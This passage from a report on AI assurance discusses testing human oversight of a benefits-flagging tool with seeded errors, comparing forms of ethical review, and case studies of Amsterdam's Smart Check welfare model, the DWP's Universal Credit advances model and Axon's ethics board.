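This oversight is useful because the caseworkers spare 135 blameless people an investigation, and a flag they uphold is more likely to be right than wrong. In signal detection theory, their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.28, where zero would mean that they could not tell wrong flags from right ones.

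But a blameless applicant in group A is still about twice as likely as one in group B to end up with a flag, because halving both rates leaves their ratio unchanged. To bring group A's rate down to group B's new rate, caseworkers would have to overturn about three-quarters of the wrong flags in group A while still overturning only half in group B. A caseworker who reviews one application at a time has no reason to do that, and it would mean treating the two groups differently.

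The caseworkers also never see the 120 errors that the tool failed to flag. They miss another 18 by overturning correct flags, so the department misses 138 of its 300 errors. An assurer who tests only the review of flags will learn nothing about the 120. To test for those, the department would have to send caseworkers some unflagged applications as well.

### What the override rate can't show

In this example, caseworkers overturn 153 of the 450 flags, or 34 per cent. If they had ignored the applications and overturned 153 flags at random, they would also have left 297 flags, but only 40 per cent of those would be right, the same as before the review. The department's override log would show the same totals in both cases.

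A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and ten are wrong. A perfect overseer overturns those ten and has an override rate of 1 per cent. An overseer who overturns ten outputs at random has the same rate but will probably catch none of the errors. One who approves everything has a rate of zero, just one percentage point below the perfect overseer's. An override rate of 1 per cent would be alarming for the benefits tool, however, because caseworkers would have caught at most five of the 270 wrong flags.

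The override rate is informative only when the assurer knows how many outputs were wrong. The log is still worth keeping because a sudden change after a software update, or one caseworker who overrides far less often than the others, gives the department something to investigate.

### How many errors does a test need?

An assurer who wants to estimate the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch can use the standard formula for sample size:

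n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

- n is the number of wrong outputs in the test.
- z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.
- p is the catch rate that the assurer expects.
- E is the margin of error.

For a catch rate of 50 per cent and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the sample size n is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1², or about 96. A margin of 5 points would take about 384. The test also needs correct outputs, to measure how often overseers object without good reason. If they wrongly overturn a tenth of these, a sample of about 138 correct outputs would give a margin of 5 points.

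The benefits tool's flags are wrong so often that ordinary work supplies enough errors for the test. Since 60 per cent of its flags are wrong, 160 flags should include about 96 wrong ones. But only 120 of the 9,550 unflagged applications contain an error, so the assurer would need more than 7,600 unflagged applications to find 96 errors. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of its outputs, the test needs about 9,600 ordinary cases, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each.

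These figures are for the caseworkers as a group. If 12 caseworkers each see eight of the 96 errors and one of them catches four, that person's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent, so the department should not rank or discipline staff on such a result. If caseworkers differ widely in ability, even the group figure will be less precise than the formula implies.

### Seeded errors

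When errors are rare, the practical way to test oversight is to place outputs known to be wrong among real ones and count how many the overseers catch. Because the assurer already knows which of the added outputs are wrong, nobody has to reinvestigate thousands of ordinary cases.

If a caseworker confirms a seeded flag, the department could stop a real person's payments. AESIA's restriction to test environments avoids this, but people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are during a busy workday. As a compromise, the department could put invented applicants into the live queue and have the software block any decision about them before it takes effect. The department would have to rely completely on that block, so it should test it before seeding any cases.

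Even harmless seeded cases take up caseworkers' time while real applicants wait. If each review takes 20 minutes, 96 seeded cases take 32 hours. The department also has to keep seeded cases out of its statistics and out of any data it later uses to retrain the tool. The ICO warns more generally that inappropriate actions by reviewers can introduce new errors into a system.

Staff can reasonably expect to be told that some cases are seeded, though not which ones. Secret tests could damage trust, and caseworkers who fear being caught out may overturn correct flags to be safe. When a caseworker misses a seeded case, it seems fairer, and probably more useful, to treat the miss first as evidence about the screen, the training or the workload.

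Seeded errors are informative only if they resemble the mistakes the system really makes. An application listing an income of minus £4,000 would be easy to catch and would make oversight look more effective than it is. Past errors that came to light later, with the personal details changed, work better, although they still leave out the kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

The proportion of cases with seeded errors also affects the result. Putting 96 errors in a batch of 500 cases would give a quick answer, but people who normally see one error in a hundred cases would see nearly one in five. They would probably become more suspicious and catch more than they do in ordinary work. Spreading the same 96 errors over 9,600 cases is more realistic, although it roughly doubles the usual error rate and could take months.

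Unfairness may show only across many cases, so an assurer would have to seed a whole batch to test whether overseers notice it. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent, which breaks the promise. But one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. The assurer can record whether the overseer noticed the gap and reported it, but the provider, the employer and a court might disagree about whether leaving the list alone was a mistake.

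## Who carries out ethical review, and does it change decisions?

Testing the overseers will not settle whether a hiring tool is acceptable if a provider, an employer and a court can disagree about whether a shortlist is fair. Ethical review is meant to address whether the tool is acceptable. Company staff, professors, auditors or the developers' own peers may carry it out, and their influence depends heavily on when they see a project and what happens if they object.

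### The main forms

Some companies have ethics boards to review their own projects. The drug company AstraZeneca has an internal board that reviews the uses of AI it considers high-risk. Axon, which sells equipment to police, appointed outsiders to its ethics board. Google set up a council of outside experts in 2019 but abolished it before it met.

Universities have a longer tradition of ethical review. In the United States, institutional review boards protect people who take part in research, but under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A project that trains a model on existing data may therefore need no review, even if the model could later harm thousands of people. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover such risks. AI conferences have a weaker version, in which reviewers can flag ethical concerns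 about a finished paper.

An ethics-based audit compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles, often ones it wrote itself. Other reviewers follow a structured method such as Z-Inspection, in which a team from several disciplines examines one system in set stages.

| Review | Who reviews | What they see | When | Can they stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Eight outside experts | Nothing; it never met | Never | No, it was advisory |
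| Stanford's review | Professors from many departments | A grant proposal and a statement of its risks | Before the money arrives | They can recommend refusal, but the funding programme decides |
| AstraZeneca's audit, 2021 | An outside professional services firm | Documents and interviews | During development and use | No, they report to the company |
| Z-Inspection | Experts from several disciplines, sometimes with the developers | Scenarios, claims and evidence | At any stage | No, they make recommendations |
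| Conference ethics flags | Peer reviewers | A finished paper | After most of the research | They can affect publication, not the research itself |

### One proposal at Stanford

Stanford's reviewers have leverage because the university's AI institute does not release a grant until the review is complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how this worked for a medicine and electrical engineering team that wanted to measure people's stress at work with a noninvasive sensor.

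The team began by writing a statement of the project's risks. Stanford asks applicants to consider risks to society as a whole, groups within it, and the rest of the world. They must then propose principles for reducing the risks and explain how their design follows them. The team recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use the sensor for surveillance. It promised to take privacy seriously but named no design feature that would protect it.

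The institute judged the scientific merit of all the applications and sent the ethics panel those it wanted to fund. At least two panellists then read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying or difficult cases. The panel asked the stress team for specific design features, and one panellist suggested giving participants their own results.

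One of the review's chairs then met the researchers. Their written reply explained how they would protect the data, but not what they would do about the risks once someone commercialised the sensor. In the end they promised that every paper from the project would explain its privacy protections and why they mattered. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk and recommended the grant.

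This seems a modest result, since an employer can buy a stress sensor without reading the papers. Another team, developing AI tutors, made firmer commitments. The panel worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and that software designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors with diverse groups, and consult experts in educational equity.

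### What researchers said they changed

In its first year, the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent all six large proposals and ten of the small ones back for a response. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist wanted to veto several. For 26 of the small proposals, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67 per cent among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those who had passed without a second round would do so only if required.

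The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six other researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's comments concerned data that the team had already collected.

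The people who run the review wrote this study, though they brought in outside researchers to do the interviews. The study had no comparison group, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included ethical review.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. For example, one team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The submission gives no figure for how many projects changed.

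### When the research is already finished

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what researchers did rather than what they said. They used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns. The team looked for later versions of the flagged submissions that had been withdrawn or rejected, and found 446.

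| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers included some whose authors had removed identifying details, obtained consent or added safety evaluations. The researchers examined 25 review histories more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One author described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, so the authors' motives are less certain than the changes in their papers.

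The 17 per cent measures visible changes, while the 58 per cent in Stanford's survey reflects researchers' own opinions, so the two are not directly comparable. A closer comparison is Stanford's interviews, in which four of 16 people named a concrete change. Some flags may have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing. The study leaves out accepted papers and could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons.

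### Auditing a company against its own principles

In November 2020, AstraZeneca published principles that its AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A year later, the company had an outside firm audit how well it was following them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people.

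Before the audit, AstraZeneca turned each principle into more concrete commitments. The fairness principle, for instance, included a commitment to try to use robust and inclusive datasets. The auditors first examined how the company governed AI as a whole, then looked at selected projects in depth. They mostly asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, and followed up on the answers. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

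The auditors did not test any models or review source code, datasets or outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" AstraZeneca also had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on its managers to choose projects. For systems that AstraZeneca had bought, neither the company nor the auditors could fully examine how the supplier had trained them.

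The approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles and led parts of the company to develop procedures to show that they were following them. But Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer as a result. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and three of its employees helped write a companion study, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024).

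Mökander notes that broad ethical assessments and narrow tests for bias depend on each other. An audit like AstraZeneca's could show that nobody had run a bias test, but not what the result would have been.

### Z-Inspection and the Dutch pilots

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists three phases of Z-Inspection: Set Up, Assess and Resolve. The team first agrees on the framework for the assessment. It then writes scenarios that describe what the system is for, who will use it or be affected by it, and what they expect from it. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies this step to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data.

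According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the team checks the developers' claims against the evidence and relates each problem to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and technical robustness. In the last phase, it recommends what to do about the problems.

These discussions can be large. *To explain or not to explain?* draws on four online workshops, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants, about a tool that supports clinical decisions. The people who initiated the tool took part and co-wrote the paper. They could answer questions that outsiders could not, but they also had a stake in how the tool was judged.

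*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) credits Z-Inspection with bringing healthcare systems closer to ethical principles and increasing trust. Its source for this claim is a paper by the method's developers, which is weak evidence that the method works.

In the Netherlands, a team combined Z-Inspection with the government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). According to Interoperable Europe, they examined a system that the province of Friesland had built to estimate nitrogen levels in nature reserves by tracking two types of grass in satellite images.

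*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on the use of the Dutch assessment in 15 public bodies. According to Privacy-Web, many participants were sceptical beforehand but came to value the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff. Some found the process slow and certain questions irrelevant. Such discussion can improve decisions, but participants' satisfaction does not show that it did so in these cases.

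### What providers and deployers overlook

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) is based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and independent experts. They discussed AI for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed AI's effects on people's rights in a structured way.

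Most of them knew that AI could threaten privacy or lead to discrimination, but they often missed the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody who made or used software for assessing children's reading mentioned the right to education, even though a wrong result could affect how a school teaches a child. In law enforcement, nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence, although one of the systems estimates whether a person has made a false complaint to the police.

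Some deployers gave questionable assurances about their systems. One said parents received a letter describing the AI's analyses of their children's reading as "completely objective". Another, whose system assesses prisoners, said two audits had found no bias, but an expert said the system appeared to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores.

Many interviewees relied on human oversight to reduce risks. The agency found it mostly unclear why they had chosen their safeguards, how well these worked, or whether anyone had tested them. Untested safeguards could make an ethical review look more thorough than it is.

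Noticing a problem did not always lead to action. One deployer of a recruitment system measured bias by gender and age but introduced no new process or policy afterwards. A deployer in education, by contrast, realised that the software might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts.

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before anyone had to carry out the assessments in Article 27 of the AI Act. The group is too small to show how common these gaps are across the EU. Interviewees may also have considered rights they didn't mention, although, strikingly, nobody working in education brought up the right to education.

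### Is ethical review just for show?

Critics of "ethics washing" argue that companies use ethical review to improve their reputation while continuing as before. Google's council is an example. The company announced it in late March 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

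The council never reviewed a project, so nobody can know whether its advice would have changed one. But Google could ignore its advice, or abolish the council if it became inconvenient. Luciano Floridi, who later co-wrote the AstraZeneca study, was a member.

Researchers can treat ethics as a formality too. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites evidence that they often skip ethics statements or write very little. The first applicants to Stanford's ethics review tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Stanford began requiring applicants to say what they would do about it.

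Defenders of ethical review reply that it works if reviewers have real power, publish their findings and start early. The evidence that power matters is fairly good, though a veto may matter mainly because it gives people a reason to negotiate. Researchers who submitted conference papers made concessions while reviewers could affect the decision, and many dropped them afterwards. Stanford's panel got answers from researchers who were waiting for their grants, although the funding programme made the final decision and the panel never recommended refusal in its first year.

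Reviewing projects early probably helps as well. Stanford's reviewers could ask for changes before most teams had begun, and the team that had already collected its data could not act on their comments. At ICLR, most authors had finished their experiments before anyone raised a concern. But the two schemes differ in their reviewers, incentives and the way researchers measured change, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from timing.

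There is less evidence on the effects of publishing reviews. AstraZeneca's audit was for internal decision-makers, and even the auditor's name is confidential. The AI Act will put summaries of rights impact assessments in a public database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Publication would let outsiders challenge a weak assessment, but it might encourage organisations to write cautious statements that reveal little. Some publicity can influence researchers. One Stanford applicant said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

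### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

Ethical verdicts may depend on who happens to be reviewing. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. The others discussed technical issues, so they may have overlooked the concern rather than rejected it.

Stanford's panellists disagreed about how hard to press applicants and when to recommend refusal. They also debated whether a flawed research method was an ethical problem. Sociologists sometimes treat it as one, because wrong conclusions can influence public policy.

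Bernstein and colleagues expect different panellists to show similar levels of concern about the same proposal, but they did not test this by giving one proposal to separate panels. The average agreement score they report, 0.96 out of 1, measures how consistently two researchers sorted the written statements and comments by topic, not whether two panellists would judge a proposal the same way.

Structured procedures can reduce some of the variation. Stanford gives panellists examples of past reviews, and Z-Inspection requires every team to consider the same seven requirements. This makes reviewers less likely to overlook a subject, and they leave a record of their reasons for others to check. But two teams could follow the same steps, agree that a diagnostic tool is accurate and hard to explain, and still disagree about whether a hospital should use it.

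Some variation is useful, because a panel of people with similar backgrounds might agree more often but miss more risks. At AstraZeneca, research staff tended to notice risks to patients, while commercial staff thought about money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same procedures across a company to check compliance with rules, but adapting open-ended risk assessments to each part of the business.

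An assurer could test a review process by giving several panels the same file and comparing the concerns they raise, how serious they think each one is, and whether they would approve the project. If the panels notice different problems, a better template or a wider range of experts might help. If they notice the same problems but disagree about whether to approve the project, the cause is more likely a difference in values, and someone will need the authority to decide.

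## Who decides when tests, ethics reviewers and affected people disagree?

In Amsterdam, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, made the decision. In November 2023 he ended Smart Check, a machine learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city's data protection officer and a consulting firm had approved the model, but a council that included benefit recipients had advised the city to stop. Three rounds of bias tests had produced conflicting results.

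MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm together. Their main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the analysis behind it is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists the model and its documentation. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

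### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to make the first selection, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was mainly to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

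The model scored each application using 15 data points about the applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Any application scoring above 0.56 went for further checks. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose a type of model that scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores, so staff could see how much each one contributed. But Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that the statistics behind each separate score can be opaque even to experts, let alone to an applicant who wants to challenge the result.

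The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' earlier choices. The training data was also quite unlike ordinary applications, since more than half of its cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

### The advisers approved and the benefit recipients objected

The data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop.

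The city's account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

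The developers treated this as advice on design. They removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. These changes addressed much of the first objection, but not whether the city should score every applicant at all, or who had agreed that it could. The city continued the work after the council stopped taking part.

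Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similar doubts. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas, and that such biases would be hard to find. He thought the city had used every recommended tool for responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

### The bias changed direction

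The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias, because the definitions conflict. It chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that needless investigations do real harm and every group should bear that harm equally. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. By another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, the same model treated Dutch applicants worse, at 39.6 per cent against 33.3 per cent for the others.

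The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western nationalities almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before launch | Roughly equal | Men, much as before |
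| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The developers corrected the first model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. They did not try to correct any other gap, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw the result as permission to continue.

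The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model made the first selection. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an enforcement officer then checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee in another department decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias. These checks could prevent a wrongful refusal, but they came too late to change which applications the model flagged.

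The journalists found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was probably too low, which the city could easily have fixed. Nobody has found a simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

The city's account is more favourable. The city says that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, but they may be closer on bias than they look, because the pilot was small. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The figure for women is about 22 per cent higher, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if the model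 treated both sexes alike.

Neither account is perfect evidence, because the journalists relied on the city to run their tests and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The decision to stop

De Koning wanted about another year to improve the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing. Groot Wassink stopped the project later that month because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April.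 The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, though the city hardly treated it as one. The alderman demanded near-certainty that the model did not discriminate, but nobody had ever asked the same of the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

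The tests were useful because they revealed a bias the designers had not intended and another among the caseworkers. The pilot showed that good results on old applications did not carry over to new ones. The Participation Council was also right to worry about discrimination, although the bias that emerged in the pilot was not the one most people had feared.

But no test could have settled whether the city may treat everyone who asks for help as a possible suspect because of how other people behaved in the past. If the pilot had halved the number of investigations and shown no bias, the model would have been easier to call proportionate, but someone who objects to profiling in principle would have had no reason to change their mind. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes an objection of this kind, arguing that risk profiling endangers many human rights and that people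 who know little about these systems are powerless to challenge them.

### A model that stayed in use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities in a benefits model but kept using it. People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance. The model estimates the risk that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

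An internal analysis of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) AI fraud detection system in February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Computer Weekly*'s "DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system" reports that the department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because a human always makes the decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, with the age and nationality details blacked out.

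A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives figures for the year to March 2025:

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65, compared with 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| People who reported an illness, compared with those who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

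The department mainly looked at whether the model was also right more often about the groups it referred more often. It treats that pattern as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. The pattern did not hold for older applicants and foreign nationals, so the department decided to retrain the model. It kept the model running in the meantime and reported "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

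Amsterdam's measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly refers, would have given a harsher result. It equals the group's referral rate multiplied by the share of its referrals that are wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of referrals of UK nationals are correct and 60 per cent are wrong. For non-UK nationals, 0.97 × 40, or 38.8 per cent, would be correct and 61.2 per cent would be wrong. Non-UK nationals would then be 2.27 × 61.2 / 60, or about 2.3, times as likely to be wrongly referred. The ratio would be at least 2.27 whatever the starting figure. Amsterdam corrected its first model because of a smaller gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

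The department still has a reasonable case for the model. The model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as checks on a random sample, and the typical person whose request it wrongly refers gets the money one day late, which is much less intrusive than a home visit. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, employees do not see a risk score or learn that the model made the referral, and they also receive control cases. This probably reduces automation bias more than a warning would.

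But the department relies on employees as its "ultimate safeguard" and also uses their decisions to measure the model's accuracy. It counts a referral as correct when an employee declines the payment. If employees were too quick to refuse foreign applicants, the model would look more accurate for foreigners than it is. The assessment doesn't compare employees' decisions with independently established answers, so it cannot show how good the safeguard is. Age was also the only legally protected characteristic it could analyse, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the questions about the others.

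The Public Law Project has raised the question of proportionality here too. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts correctly flagged rejections at about 2,300 a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the 1.4 million advances paid. The IMA (2026) asked whether the model uses nationality and accepted the department's assurance that it does not, based partly on classified information. But this does not explain the gap in referrals, because a model can be biased by nationality without using it as an input, as Amsterdam's first model was.

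The department continues to rely on the human decision-maker. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures. A month later it was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. It again said that staff would make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

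### Axon's board could only resign

The outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had some early influence. In 2019 the board advised against facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, for use when an officer might otherwise shoot someone. The board voted 8–4 against it. According to the public statement members issued when they resigned, they knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they had also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and were starting work on a public report.

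On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools. The plan went far beyond the police trial that the board had rejected, and members had begged the company not to announce it. Within days, nine members, a majority of the board, had resigned, and Axon had paused the project.

The resignations and bad publicity apparently stopped the drones after the vote failed to. Board members can resign only once, and the threat of resigning works only on a company that cares about its reputation.

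### Possible rules for settling a conflict

If Axon's ethics reviewers had held a veto, their vote would have stopped the trial. The best argument for a veto is that the people who bear a system's risks often get none of the profit, and that some wrongs should not be accepted in exchange for savings. An organisation that can overrule its reviewers will be most tempted to do so when the project is valuable, which may be when review matters most.

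However, a veto lets unelected people make the final decision, and different panels may decide differently. The Axon trial would have had a majority if three of the eight members who voted no had voted yes. A veto also gives an organisation a reason to appoint agreeable panel members. And vetoing a new system leaves the existing one in place, which may be worse.

A milder rule lets the organisation go ahead, but only after publishing the reviewers' objections and its reasons for rejecting them. This keeps the decision with whoever has to answer for it and makes good advice harder to ignore quietly. The DWP shows how this can work. It at first withheld its fairness results because of concerns that publishing them would help fraudsters, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee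 criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, it committed to publishing its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

Meuwese and colleagues want to build a public collection of such judgements, a little like case law. All three have roles at Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that convened a panel of experts and stakeholders to judge a welfare model in Rotterdam. The panel concluded that, under strict conditions, a city may use profiling to select people for review, preferably alongside manual selection and random samples. It found Rotterdam's model too hard to explain, and listed which characteristics a city may and may not use. Another city could use that judgement as a starting point.

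The weakness is that an organisation can reply without changing anything. Amsterdam removed variables in response to the Participation Council but never resolved the council's main objection. A good rule would require an answer to the objection itself before launch.

Many organisations treat ethical concerns as one consideration among several, as the DWP did when it weighed disparities against fraud prevention, payment delays and its safeguards. This approach is appealing because most choices involve losses on both sides. Rejecting a biased model may leave decisions to caseworkers who are more biased, and checking requests at random would put more honest claimants through a check for each fraud found.

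The organisation that wants the system usually decides how much each consideration counts, and it doesn't have to treat any finding as serious enough to stop the system. The DWP, for example, calls a disparity "notable" when one group's rate is less than 0.80 or more than 1.25 times another's, but it sets no level at which it would switch the model off.

Finally, ethical review could come before any technical work, so that nobody builds a system until reviewers have accepted its purpose. By the time a system has test results, the organisation has spent money on it and staff have tied their careers and reputations to it. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council gave its advice two months before the first bias results. If the city had settled the council's objection then, it might have avoided much of the cost and spared some applicants an unnecessary investigation. Once the developers had corrected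 the bias by nationality, it was also easy to treat the model as fair and forget that the council had objected to profiling itself.

Early reviewers have little evidence, so they might reject a system that would have reduced harm. Without the tests, Amsterdam would probably not have learned that its caseworkers were biased. Plans also change, as when Axon's board considered a limited police trial and the company then announced drones for schools. An early review should therefore settle only whether the purpose is acceptable, and approval should lapse if the purpose changes.

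### Who should have the last word?

All of these rules can leave too much to experts. Engineers choose how to measure fairness and ethicists choose which harms to take seriously, but neither group has a mandate from the public. Amsterdam's city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, after years of work on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. She thought councillors should have debated what kinds of profiling are justified and what counts as bias, which in her view "you cannot put into a checkbox".

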